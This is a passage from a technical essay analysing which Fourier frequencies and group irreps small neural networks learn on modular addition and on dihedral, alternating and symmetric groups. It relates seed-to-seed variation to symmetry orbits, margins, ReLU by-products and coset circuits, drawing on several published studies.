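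This estimate is rough, because weight decay and later training change the proportions, and it doesn't fit the transformers well. None of the nine transformers modulo 113 has a pair (k, 2k), though this is not remarkable, since only 1.8 such pairs in total would be expected by chance. But by the estimate above, a transformer with three main frequencies should have by-products with a correlation of about 0.02, and the lists for the four transformers of Chughtai and colleagues, made with the same threshold, don't contain any. One possible reason is that a transformer's neurons reach the logits through two matrices in a row, and weight decay on a product of matrices tends to remove weak components. The simpler networks have a single output matrix.

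Training the simpler networks with squaring neurons could test the explanation. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 has no term in 4θ, the surplus of doubles should disappear.

Another candidate is the neurons that combine several multiples of one frequency, which McCracken and colleagues call fine-tuning neurons. In one network they analyse, a group of four such neurons contains the frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest. These are the first six odd multiples of 42 modulo 91 (for example, 3 × 42 = 126, which is 35). He and colleagues similarly found faint components at 3k and 5k in ReLU neurons.

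Odd multiples would produce a surplus of triples rather than doubles modulo 113, and no such surplus appears. McCracken and colleagues also describe fine-tuning neurons as having half an ordinary frequency, which could produce doubled pairs only if the ordinary frequency were also present. In that network, the fine-tuning neurons have frequency 42, whose double is 7, but the other neurons mostly have frequencies 35, 25 and 8, and none has 7. The fine-tuning neurons also matter little for the task, since deleting the whole group hardly changed the accuracy. The waves that ReLU adds remain the better explanation of the doubles.

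If this is right, fewer of the listed frequencies are independent than the lists suggest. Run 2 would have about six independent frequencies, and the other five would follow from them. This would also resolve an apparent conflict, since McCracken and colleagues found that networks avoid doubles, while the lists from 2023 contain many. Networks may avoid pairs of strong frequencies in which one is double the other, because such pairs have small margins, even though each strong frequency produces a weak double.

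### The number of frequencies

A relabelling never merges or splits frequencies, so their number is another invariant. A network with three key frequencies can't be a relabelled version of one with four. Of the nine transformers modulo 113, three have three frequencies, five have four and one has five. If those proportions were typical, variation in the number of frequencies would add about 1.4 bits to the entropy of the choice, and relabelling couldn't account for any of them.

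The full list of orbits for p = 11 shows that more frequencies allow a larger margin. The last column gives the margin divided by the number of frequencies, since a network could otherwise increase its margin just by adding weight.

| Example of the orbit | Margin | Margin per frequency |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| {1, 2} | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| {1, 3} | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.89 | 0.63 |
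| {1, 2, 4} | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 3.54 | 0.89 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 5.50 | 1.10 |

A well-chosen set can beat a larger one. For the same total weight, {1, 3} has a slightly better margin than {1, 2, 3}.

For large p, a few frequencies are enough. The theorem by McCracken and colleagues about log p random frequencies gives an explicit number. If a network uses m random frequencies with equal weights, the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ as long as

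m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, the right side is ln p, which is 4.7 for p = 113. Five random frequencies therefore have an even chance of a margin above 0.78.

McCracken and colleagues treat the frequencies, divided by p, as the coordinates of a random point in an m-dimensional cube. A wrong answer at distance d scores nearly as high as the right one only if d times this point lies close to a point whose coordinates are all whole numbers. They add up the volumes of the regions where this happens and find that the total shrinks quickly as m grows. They replace each cosine by a parabola and call the argument a heuristic, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the logarithmic form.

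The formula explains why a few frequencies suffice but not why a network doesn't learn more. The networks of Ding and colleagues learned more frequencies with a larger embedding, but more capacity doesn't always have this effect. McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies in wider networks and in deeper ones. The deeper networks still had better margins, which McCracken and colleagues attribute to later layers repeating the first layer's computation. The transformers of Chughtai and colleagues also learned fewer frequencies than the simpler networks, although they have more parameters. The weak doubles may account for part of this difference.

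In the conference talk *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries*, Abbott and Machta reported that much simpler networks also use only a small part of the available frequencies, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to attention.

### Networks that use every frequency

At the other extreme, some networks use every frequency, which leaves no choice of set. A network needs all of them to reach the largest possible margin for a given total weight. As d runs from 1 to p − 1, the values of cos(2πkd/p) add up to −1 for every k. If the weights add up to 1, the average score of the wrong answers is therefore −1/(p − 1), whichever frequencies the network uses. The highest wrong score can't be below this average, so the margin is at most 1 + 1/(p − 1). A network reaches this limit only if all the wrong answers score the same, which happens only when it uses every frequency with equal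 weight. For p = 11 the limit is 1.10, the last entry in the table.

The result is harder to prove for actual weights, because one has to show that no other arrangement of neurons does better. Morwani and colleagues proved it for the sum of two numbers, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of any number of terms. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose neurons raise their summed input to a power (squaring it when there are two terms). If such a network is wide enough and its weights have the largest margin possible for a fixed overall size, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. Li, Liang and colleagues also trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

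For two terms, the theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 448 for p = 113, while the simpler networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128. It also measures the size of the weights in an unusual way. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) examines a network with one neuron and shows that training need not lead that neuron to a single frequency.

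In practice, the architecture seems to determine whether a network uses all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues write that they don't know why a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number used to a handful.

A plausible answer is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a frequency's strength α in the logits is a product of two layers of weights, so the smallest penalty needed to reach that strength is proportional to α. Ten frequencies of strength 1 then carry the same penalty as one frequency of strength 10, so a network with enough neurons can spread its weight over all the frequencies and gain a larger margin without increasing the penalty.

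An embedding or a second hidden layer adds a third factor to the product, and the smallest penalty becomes proportional to α^(2/3). Splitting the same total strength among m frequencies now multiplies the penalty by m^(1/3), so adding a frequency is worthwhile only while the margin is still rising quickly. This fits the findings of Ding and colleagues, whose networks had an embedding and two hidden layers and kept every frequency when there was no weight decay. The argument doesn't give the exact number of frequencies or account for how training reaches the solution.

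Even with all the frequencies, a real network doesn't give all wrong answers the same score. He et al. calculate the logits for squaring neurons when every frequency has the same number of neurons and the phases are balanced. When the inputs a and b differ, all wrong answers have the same score except 2a and 2b, which rise half as far above the others as the correct answer does. These two higher scores come from the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) in each neuron. He et al. also compared this network with others that had the same number of neurons but fewer frequencies or unevenly spread phases, and the balanced network with all frequencies had the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

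Multiplying the full set of frequencies by a unit gives back the full set, so for these networks the only orbit has one member. Different seeds can still produce different numbers of neurons for each frequency, or different phases.

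## Composite moduli, where frequencies fall into several classes

With a composite modulus, individual frequencies fall into different classes, whereas with a prime modulus only sets of frequencies can. Symmetry therefore can't determine whether a network trained modulo 15 is more likely to learn frequency 1 or frequency 3. Two published results appear to conflict on this question. An experiment modulo 66 found that networks learn certain kinds of frequency more often, but according to a theorem that covers modulus 15, every frequency is equally likely to be learned.

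### Frequencies that share a factor with the modulus

Multiplying a frequency k by a unit doesn't change gcd(k, n), the largest factor that k shares with the modulus n. Frequencies with different common factors therefore lie in different orbits. Frequencies with the same common factor always lie in the same orbit. Take 6 and 3 modulo 15. Dividing both by 3 leaves 2 and 1 modulo 5, and multiplying by 3 turns 2 into 1, since 2 × 3 = 6. The number 3 isn't a unit modulo 15, but 3 + 5 = 8 is, and it has the same effect modulo 5. Indeed 8 × 6 = 48, which is 3 modulo 15. One can always find such a unit, so there is one orbit for each divisor of n except n itself:

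| Modulus | Common factor | Frequencies in the orbit | Remainders the frequency distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | all 15 |
| 15 | 3 | 3, 6 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 66 | 1 | 1, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 23, 25, 29, 31 | all 66 |
| 66 | 2 | 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20, 26, 28, 32 | 33 |
| 66 | 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 | 22 |
| 66 | 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 11 |
| 66 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 66 | 22 | 22 | 3 |
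| 66 | 33 | 33 | 2 |

The last column comes from cancelling the common factor. For frequency 5 modulo 15, cos(2π·5a/15) = cos(2πa/3), which has the same value at a = 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. In general, a cosine whose frequency shares a common factor g with n depends only on the remainder of a after division by n/g, so it has the same value at all g numbers that share a remainder. Such a set of numbers is called a coset. McCracken and colleagues show this in a network trained modulo 91, where the two main directions of variation in the embedding both have frequency 35. Since 35 and 91 share the factor 7, the 91 numbers fall on only 13 points when plotted along these directions, with seven numbers on each.

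A circuit with such a frequency adds correctly modulo n/g but gives g candidates the same top score. Frequency 5 alone leaves a five-way tie modulo 15, and frequencies 3 and 6 together leave a three-way tie, however many neurons the network has. A set of frequencies can't solve the task exactly when some factor greater than 1 divides both n and every frequency in the set. This never happens with a prime modulus.

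Frequencies 3 and 5 do work together, because the remainders after division by 5 and by 3 determine a number modulo 15. This is the Chinese remainder theorem, and McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to handle composite moduli in this way. But {3, 5} has only a modest margin. With equal weights, the seven orbits of pairs modulo 15 compare as follows:

| Example of the orbit | Margin |
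|---|---|
| {1, 4} | 1.19 |
| {1, 6} | 1.02 |
| {1, 3} | 0.78 |
| {1, 5} | 0.69 |
| {3, 5} | 0.69 |
| {1, 2} | 0.42 |
| {3, 6} | 0 |

Near-ties can occur at prime moduli. With frequency 11 modulo 66, adding 6 to a number moves it a full turn round the circle, so its cosine doesn't change. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same step covers only 66/67 of a turn, and a candidate 6 away from the correct answer still scores 0.996. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set of numbers that are barely distinguishable at a given frequency, and argue that networks use exact and approximate cosets in the same way.

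### Equal odds within an orbit

The equivariance argument, which shows that frequencies are equally likely if a relabelling can exchange them, still holds within each orbit. Modulo 15, frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 7 must be equally likely, and so must 3 and 6. The argument doesn't relate these two orbits to each other or to frequency 5. Modulo 66, a histogram of learned frequencies could have up to seven different heights. Symmetry doesn't constrain frequencies 11, 22 and 33, because each is alone in its orbit.

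The orbits help to separate real preferences from accidents. McCracken and colleagues looked at neurons that combine several frequencies and counted how often each frequency appeared across 100,000 seeds modulo 91. Frequencies 22 and 44 were the least common, and 13, 26 and 39 were also fairly rare. The last three make up the whole orbit of frequencies that share the factor 13 with 91, so training may disfavour them. But 22 and 44 belong to an orbit of 36 frequencies that share no factor with 91. If every seed had its own training split, only chance or the approximate counting method could make these two rarer than the other 34.

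### The preference modulo 66

McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on arithmetic modulo 66, with one or four hidden layers, and report that every architecture was more likely to learn frequencies that form exact cosets than other frequencies. In another experiment in their appendix, they trained two kinds of transformer and a network without attention, using 500 seeds and a trained embedding for each, and concluded that networks are more likely to learn some cosets than others.

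The size of the preference appears only in histograms, with no numerical estimate or significance test. A small preference would be hard to see with 500 seeds. If each network learned four of the 33 frequencies at random, each frequency would appear in about 61 networks, with a standard deviation of about 7.

Chance alone would also produce many frequencies that share a factor with 66, since 23 of the 33 do. Four frequencies drawn at random would include 2.8 such frequencies on average, and at least one 99.5% of the time. Evidence for a preference must therefore come from the heights of individual bars.

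The appendix also reports that when a network learned frequency 22 or 33, substantially fewer neurons than usual had that frequency. This makes sense because frequency 33 only distinguishes even numbers from odd ones and frequency 22 only distinguishes three remainders, so the circuit has few cases to cover. McCracken and colleagues ask why the same doesn't happen for every coset. Frequency 6, for example, distinguishes 11 remainders, so it may need nearly as many neurons as an ordinary frequency.

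They treat both the preference modulo 66 and the flat histogram modulo 91 as strong evidence for their approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. That algorithm is compatible with both outcomes, so these histograms don't test it. The difference between the two moduli still needs an explanation.

### A theorem that gives every frequency the same odds

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that the learned frequencies are distributed much more evenly than symmetry requires. Like Theorem 5.3, which predicts the winning frequency in a single neuron, its Theorem 5.1 assumes squaring neurons with shared input weights and, for cyclic groups, an odd n, so that no frequency is its own conjugate. Each neuron's input and output weights start at random points on a sphere. Under these conditions, each neuron ends with a single frequency, all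 non-trivial frequencies are equally likely, and the neuron's phase is uniformly random and independent of its frequency.

The paper also describes training 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15, with each number written as its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. The neurons spread almost evenly over the seven frequencies, with about 146 for each. Task symmetry would also have allowed every neuron to learn one of the frequencies 1, 2, 4 and 7, and none to learn 3, 5 or 6.

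The extra evenness comes from the loss early in training. For inputs a and b, the cross-entropy loss is

−f(a, b, a+b) + log Σ_c exp f(a, b, c).

While the logits are small, the second term is approximately log n plus the average logit, which is why training at first raises the correct logit relative to the average. Consider one neuron with input weights θ and θ′ and output weights ξ. Squaring its input gives

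θ(a)² + θ′(b)² + 2θ(a)θ′(b).

The first two terms depend on only one input each. Summed over the whole table, they raise the correct logit no more than the average one, so they drop out. Up to a positive constant, the product term contributes the energy

Ω = Σₖ θ̂ₖ · θ̂′ₖ · ξ̂ₖ*,

where k runs from 1 to n − 1, the star means complex conjugation, and θ̂ₖ = (1/n) Σₐ θ(a) exp(−2πika/n) is the component of θ at frequency k. For odd n, we can combine k with n − k and write each component as a magnitude and a phase:

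Ω = ¼ Σₖ αₖ α′ₖ βₖ cos(φₖ + φ′ₖ − ψₖ),

with k now running from 1 to (n − 1)/2. When the two inputs share their weights, this is the sum that determined which frequency took over a neuron modulo 23. (Irreps of higher dimension contribute matrices instead of single numbers.)

Every frequency has the same coefficient in this sum, so permuting the components among the frequencies in the same way in all three lists of weights leaves the energy unchanged. The seven frequencies modulo 15 have 5,040 permutations, and only four of them come from multiplying by a unit.

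The proof repeats the equivariance argument with this larger symmetry. The argument applies because the starting point is drawn uniformly from a sphere, so every shuffled start is as likely as the original. All seven frequencies therefore form a single orbit under the symmetry of the early dynamics, although they form three orbits under the symmetry of the task.

Exchanging frequencies 1 and 3, for example, replaces each weight with a mixture of many weights. The exchange therefore rotates the space of weights rather than just reordering the tokens, and Adam isn't equivariant under rotations.

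The energy also only approximates the true loss. The paper proves that training on the energy stays close to training on the true loss over any fixed length of time, provided the output scale is small enough. Its experiment enforces this condition by training in two stages. The neurons first learn their frequencies while the output scale is fixed at a small value, and then only the scale changes. The frequencies therefore can't change once the logits are large.

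### Why the two results may both be right

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Networks modulo 66 | Network modulo 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | squaring |
| Optimizer | Adam | gradient descent with weights of fixed length |
| Training data | 90% of the table | full table |
| Trained embedding | yes, in the 500-seed runs | no |
| Hidden layers | one or four | one |
| Frequencies free to change late in training | yes | no |

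Because 66 is even, frequency 33 is its own conjugate, and Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply. The paper leaves such cases open but includes an experiment modulo 30, where frequency 15 is its own conjugate. Most neurons behaved as before, but those that learned frequency 15 had only a sign instead of a continuous phase. Frequency 33 could therefore be learned more or less often than the others modulo 66, even if the energy alone determines which frequencies are learned. The other 32 frequencies are interchangeable in the energy formula, so any preference for 11 or 22 must come from something the formula omits.

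Part of the conflict may arise because McCracken and colleagues count how many networks contain a frequency, while the result modulo 15 is a count of the neurons with each frequency in one network. A frequency could appear in more networks than average but have fewer neurons in each, as 22 and 33 do. The preference might shrink or reverse if neurons were counted instead.

A trained embedding makes a network keep only a few frequencies, which must solve the task together. Modulo 66, about 5% of sets of four frequencies fail, mostly because all four are even. If all working sets were equally likely, frequencies with common factor 2 would be about 10% less common than those with no common factor. This effect works against the reported preference and appears only late in training, when the network must separate tied candidates. Modulo 91, only one in 10,000 sets of four fails, so the effect would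 be negligible.

The effect of ReLU also differs between the two moduli. As calculated for the networks modulo 113, a ReLU neuron of frequency k produces a weak by-product at 2k. Modulo 91, doubling is a relabelling, so every frequency is the double of exactly one frequency. Modulo 66, a double is always even, so only the even frequencies, which all share the factor 2 with 66, receive by-products. It isn't obvious whether this would make networks more or less likely to learn the even frequencies.

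Adam could create a preference in the reported direction. Its first step moves every weight by the same distance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is a wave of frequency k, the step is a square wave, which also contains multiples of k. Modulo 66, the share of the step's squared size that stays at the original frequency is 100% for frequency 33, 89% for 11 and 22, and 81% to 82% for all the others. Modulo 91, it is 81% to 82% for every frequency. This would fit both a preference modulo 66 and a flat histogram modulo 91. But the effect needs one frequency to dominate the gradient, and early gradients mix many, so it may come too late to have much influence on which frequencies the network learns.

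Of all these differences, only depth has been tested directly on a composite modulus. The preference modulo 66 appeared with one hidden layer as well as with four, so depth can't be the whole explanation. He and colleagues found every frequency in a ReLU network, but its modulus, 23, is prime and has only one orbit, so the result can't show a preference between orbits. When they replaced ReLU after training, that network stayed perfectly accurate with the absolute value or the fourth power, but its accuracy fell to about 4% with the cube, which has no even part. This shows which functions work with the frequencies already learned, but not which frequencies the network would have learned if trained with each function. McCracken and colleagues compared networks with and without a trained embedding on moduli from 59 to 66, but they report how many frequencies the networks learned, not which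 ones. Neither group varied width on a composite modulus to see whether it changes the balance between orbits.

Modulus 33 would suit a direct comparison because it is odd, so Theorem 5.1 applies, and because its frequency 11 distinguishes only three remainders, as frequency 22 does modulo 66. One could start with the squaring network trained by gradient descent, which should spread its neurons evenly over all 16 frequencies. Changing the activation, the optimizer and the embedding one at a time would show which change, if any, makes frequency 11 more or less common than the other frequencies.

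## Representations of non-commutative groups

Automorphisms can exchange nearly all the irreps of a dihedral group of prime index but none of the irreps of S₅. Relabelling should therefore account for more of the variation between seeds in some groups than in others. For each of several groups, Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers and four simpler networks without attention, and listed each network's key irreps.

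### Dihedral groups

The two-dimensional irreps, 29 for D₅₉ and 30 for D₆₁, behave like frequencies modulo a prime: single ones are interchangeable, but most sets are not. The gaps on a ring, built here by repeated doubling, again show whether two sets share an orbit. These are the transformers with three or four two-dimensional irreps:

| Run | Two-dimensional irreps, in ring order | Gaps | Sign irrep |
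|---|---|---|---|
| D₅₉, run 1 | 2, 5, 21 | 5, 4, 20 | yes |
| D₅₉, run 2 | 1, 23, 15 | 15, 12, 2 | no |
| D₅₉, run 3 | 20, 26, 22 | 9, 9, 11 | no |
| D₅₉, run 4 | 1, 4, 16, 24 | 2, 2, 20, 5 | yes |
| D₆₁, run 2 | 4, 24, 18 | 7, 4, 19 | yes |
| D₆₁, run 3 | 8, 28, 23 | 18, 6, 6 | yes |
| D₆₁, run 4 | 2, 6, 13 | 6, 3, 21 | no |

Any two runs on the same group differ by more than a relabelling. Run 1 on D₆₁ ended with nine two-dimensional irreps and a test loss of 0.065, while the other seven had losses below 10⁻⁵. There are 3,654 ways to choose three of 29 irreps, and relabelling divides them into 126 orbits. If all choices are equally likely, relabelling accounts for 4.9 of the 11.8 bits needed to specify one, or 41%, close to the 39% for three frequencies modulo 113.

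Every automorphism leaves the sign irrep unchanged, so the probability that a network learns it can differ from that of the other irreps. It appears in seven of the eight simpler networks and four of the eight transformers, while an average two-dimensional irrep appears in 36% and 13% of them, respectively. The sign irrep only distinguishes rotations from reflections, so it can't solve the task by itself, but it rules out half the candidate answers.

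As with addition modulo 113, the simpler networks learn k and 2k together more often than expected by chance. Their eight lists contain 54 pairs of the form (k, 2k), against an expected 29, a difference of about seven standard deviations. They contain only 21 pairs of the form (k, 3k). On rotations, irrep k is the same as frequency k, so ReLU by-products are again a likely cause of the extra (k, 2k) pairs.

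### A₅

In A₅, the only exchange is between the two three-dimensional irreps, 3d-a and 3d-b. It changes a network's set of key irreps only if the set contains exactly one of the two, which happened in one run of eight. Six runs had both, and the other, a transformer, had only the four-dimensional irrep. The exchange therefore adds one bit of variation in one run and none in the other seven, although the eight runs produced six different sets.

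The margins may explain why the two irreps appear together. Each has trace 3 at the correct answer and trace 1.62 for errors in one class of five-cycles, which leaves a margin of 1.38. The class differs between the two irreps, so if a network adds them with equal weight, the correct answer scores 6 and the best wrong answer scores 1. The margin rises to 5, so a network that has learned one of them gains a lot from learning the other.

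By symmetry, the two irreps should be equally likely to be learned first in the six runs with both. The lists give the irreps in the order learned, and 3d-a comes first in five of the six. A split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time by chance.

### S₆

The four five-dimensional irreps of S₆ are standard, standard × sign, 5d-a and 5d-b. The outer automorphism of S₆ pairs standard with either 5d-a or 5d-b, and standard × sign with the other. All four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₆ learned 5d-b and no other five-dimensional irrep. Three of them also learned the sign irrep.

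No transformer learned the partner of 5d-b, whichever irrep that is. If a network is equally likely to pick either member of a pair, the probability that four networks all make the same choice is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, which is too high to count as evidence against equal odds. Four more runs with the same result would lower the probability to 1/128, provided that each seed drew its own training set.

The simpler networks learned these sets:

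- {5d-b, standard × sign, 5d-a, standard}
- {sign, standard, 5d-b}
- {sign, standard × sign, 5d-a, 5d-b, standard}
- {sign, 5d-b, standard × sign, standard}

No automorphism of the group turns one of these sets into another, whichever way the names pair up. Only two of the sets have the same size, and only one of those two contains the sign irrep, which every automorphism fixes.

### S₅

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 simpler networks on S₅ from different seeds. The sign and standard irreps were the most common. Standard × sign and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often, in roughly equal numbers, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks had two key irreps, typically sign and standard, but some had more. Automorphisms can't explain any of this variation, because S₅ has no outer automorphisms.

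The sign and standard irreps complement each other. The standard irrep has trace 4 at the correct answer and 2 when the error is a single swap, so its margin is 2. A single swap is an odd permutation, which the sign irrep penalises, so adding the sign irrep with half the weight raises the margin to 3. Standard × sign has a margin of 3 on its own and gains nothing from the sign irrep. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks preferred the standard irrep, since standard × sign performs better for the same total weight. That advantage mostly disappears once a network has learned the sign irrep. The network they analysed most closely learned the sign irrep around step 250 and the standard irrep at about step 50,000.

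Of the four transformers trained on S₅, two learned {sign, standard} and two learned {sign, standard × sign}. The two that learned {sign, standard} had nearly equal test losses, 9.39 × 10⁻⁸ and 9.51 × 10⁻⁸, as expected if their solutions are equivalent. But having the same key irreps doesn't guarantee that two networks have equivalent solutions. Two of the simpler networks also had exactly sign and standard as key irreps, yet the traces of these irreps accounted for 85% of the variance in one network's logits and 59% in the other's.

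### Coset circuits

Researchers disagree about what networks learn on S₅. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply representation matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same simple architecture from 128 seeds on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and found no such multiplication except for the sign irrep. In nearly every neuron, the weights for each input take only a few distinct values, and the permutations that share a value form a coset of some subgroup. A subgroup H is a subset of the group that is itself a group, and its cosets are the sets gH and Hg for each element g of the group. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of S₅, and each coset gH consists of the permutations that send object 1 to one particular place.

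A typical neuron depends on whether the product ab sends object j to object i, where b acts first. It attaches a value to each of the five objects, say 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The weight for a is the value of the object that a sends to i, and the weight for b is minus the value of the object to which b sends j. The two weights cancel exactly when these objects are the same, that is, when ab sends j to i. If their sum is positive, the neuron is active and lowers the scores of all candidates that send j to i. The 25 combinations of i and j together identify any of the 120 permutations.

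The interventions support this account. In 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, Stander and colleagues could delete every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern without changing accuracy. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training, the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset circuit explains this drop, because negative sums are also evidence that ab doesn't send j to i, and ReLU discards them.

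Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two accounts describe the same weights. The standard irrep acts on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors u₁ to u₅, and its matrices permute these vectors just as the permutations permute the objects. Each neuron in the circuit belongs to a pair (uᵢ, uⱼ), and up to scale its weights for a, b and c are

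uᵢᵀρ(a)v, −vᵀρ(b)uⱼ and −uᵢᵀρ(c)uⱼ,

where all 25 neurons share the vector v. These weights are combinations of the irrep's matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues said. But ρ(a) only permutes the five vectors, so the weight for a can take just five values, and it is constant on cosets.

Wu and colleagues turned their description into a program that proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The program proves at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their S₅ networks, and runs three times faster than trying every input. Neither earlier account alone gave useful bounds. The description is less complete for the other 55% of networks, or at least harder to turn into a proof.

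One can add up the 25 neurons by hand. Let vₖ be the inner product of v and uₖ, and let w = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is correct. Then

score(c) = constant − ½ Σₖ |v_w(k) − vₖ|,

where w(k) is the object to which w sends k. If we place the five objects on a line at positions v₁ to v₅, a wrong answer loses score in proportion to the total distance that w moves them. The correct answer moves nothing and scores highest, as long as no two objects have the same position.

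### Choices that irrep labels hide

Subgroups H and gHg⁻¹ are called conjugate. The five subgroups of S₅ that each leave one object in place are conjugate to one another, and inner automorphisms exchange them. A complete circuit uses all 25 combinations and therefore involves all five subgroups, so networks with complete circuits do not differ in which of the five they use. A list of irreps could not show such a difference.

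Networks can differ in the order of the objects on the line. Replacing a by ag⁻¹ and b by gb doesn't change the product ab, so it is a task symmetry, made of an inner automorphism and two translations. It leaves the key irreps unchanged, since no relabelling can exchange this group's irreps, but it moves the five positions to different objects. Equivariant training makes all 120 orders equally likely. If the positions are evenly spaced, an order and its reverse give the same scores, so there are 60 different functions and 5.9 bits of variation, all of it due to relabelling.

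A network with several circuits has several orders, and a relabelling rearranges all of them in the same way. If two objects are neighbours in one order and far apart in another, they remain so in any relabelled network. The relation between the orders is therefore a real feature of the solution, like the ratio of two frequencies. It probably also affects the margin, since one order barely separates the correct answer from an answer that swaps two neighbours, while another order can place those two neighbours far apart. Relabelling also cannot change the spacing of the positions.

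This may explain why networks with the same key irreps can have such different logits. The trace of the standard irrep depends only on how many objects w leaves in place. For one circuit with evenly spaced positions, the trace accounts for 53% of the variance in the scores. Averaging over several orders makes the distances more equal and brings the scores closer to the trace. The S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely had 119 neurons for the standard irrep, enough for four complete circuits, and the traces explained 85% of its logits.

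The S₆ transformers include a similar case. Runs 3 and 4 both learned {sign, 5d-b} and look nearly identical, with test losses of 1.82 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.87 × 10⁻⁶ and traces that explain 49.5% and 49.6% of the logits. Run 2 learned the same two irreps, but its loss is 2.91 × 10⁻⁶ and its traces explain 66% of the logits, whereas an exact relabelling would have left both numbers unchanged.

Stander and colleagues found that circuits for a subgroup of order 10 (the symmetries of a pentagon) used one of the two five-dimensional irreps of S₅ in some runs and the other in others. They argue that the circuits behave identically and that labelling them by irrep creates a false distinction. But no relabelling of S₅ exchanges the two irreps, and their traces on a single swap are 1 and −1, so circuits built from them should give some wrong answers different scores.

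Coset circuits also help identify the S₆ irreps labelled 5d-a and 5d-b. Stander and colleagues report that every network has at least a few neurons for the subgroups that leave one object in place. In S₆, these neurons belong to the standard irrep. The outer automorphism turns these subgroups into six exceptional copies of S₅, whose neurons belong to the standard irrep's partner. By symmetry, nearly every network should have these neurons too. In the four simpler S₆ networks above, standard and 5d-b each appear four times, standard × sign three times and 5d-a twice, so 5d-b is probably the partner of the standard irrep. Neurons for the ordinary and exceptional copies of S₅ should be equally common in the 100 S₆ networks, which would be a much better test of equal odds than four transformers.

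### What sets the odds between orbits

Symmetry doesn't determine the relative odds of different orbits. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* considers two possible influences, energy and initial weight. In its model, a neuron that settles on a real irrep of dimension d can reach an energy of at most 1/√d times the one-dimensional maximum. In the experiment on S₄, which has irreps of dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, neurons settled on the higher-dimensional irreps more often. If the highest attainable energy decided the outcome, they should have favored the low-dimensional ones.

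The paper attributes this to the starting weights. An irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, and random weights give each entry the same squared size on average. On S₄, each three-dimensional irrep therefore starts with 39% of the squared weight outside the trivial irrep, compared with 17% for the two-dimensional irrep and 4% for the sign irrep, and training then amplifies this lead.

The ReLU networks on S₅ don't follow this pattern. The table compares each irrep's share of the initial weight with the number of neurons that a circuit of the kind described by Wu and colleagues would need. They found one neuron for each pair of vectors, so an irrep whose smallest suitable set has m vectors needs m² neurons. (The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit with two.)

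| Irrep of S₅ | Initial share | Vectors | Neurons | In 50 ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1% | 2 | 2 | among the most common |
| standard | 13% | 5 | 25 | among the most common |
| standard × sign | 13% | 10 | 100 | less common |
| 2+2+1 (dimension 5) | 21% | 6 | 36 | less common |
| 3+2 (dimension 5) | 21% | 10 | 100 | less common |
| six-dimensional | 30% | 20 | 400 | never |

The six-dimensional irrep has the largest initial share but never appears, while the sign irrep has the smallest and appears in most networks. The number of neurons fits these results better than initial share does. These networks had 128 hidden neurons, which is too few for a complete circuit of the six-dimensional irrep and enough for only one complete circuit of standard × sign. Chughtai and colleagues also saw some small networks drop the sign irrep late in training and learn a higher-dimensional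 irrep, as if the two competed for neurons. The transformers had 512 hidden neurons, and two of the four learned standard × sign.

There is evidence against this explanation too. The two five-dimensional irreps need 36 and 100 neurons but were about equally common. Chughtai and colleagues also varied the width from 32 to 256 neurons and noticed no effect on which irreps the networks learned. And the S₄ experiment counted neurons, while the S₅ experiment counted networks in which an irrep appeared. The sign irrep could be in nearly every network and still have very few neurons, as in the closely analysed network, where it had seven.

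The preference for standard over standard × sign is easier to interpret because the two have the same dimension and the same initial share. For squaring neurons, the energy treats real irreps of equal dimension alike, so they should be equally likely early in training, but with ReLU they are not. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained 20 networks on S₅ and describe the two irreps as tied, since each is a smallest irrep that can solve the task alone. They don't know why the one from the coset circuits, which is the standard irrep, won in all 20 runs.

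No automorphism exchanges the two representations, so symmetry does not enforce the tie between them. If one did, a result of 20 to 0 in either direction would have a probability of about one in 500,000. The difference between 25 and 100 neurons is one possible reason the tie breaks.

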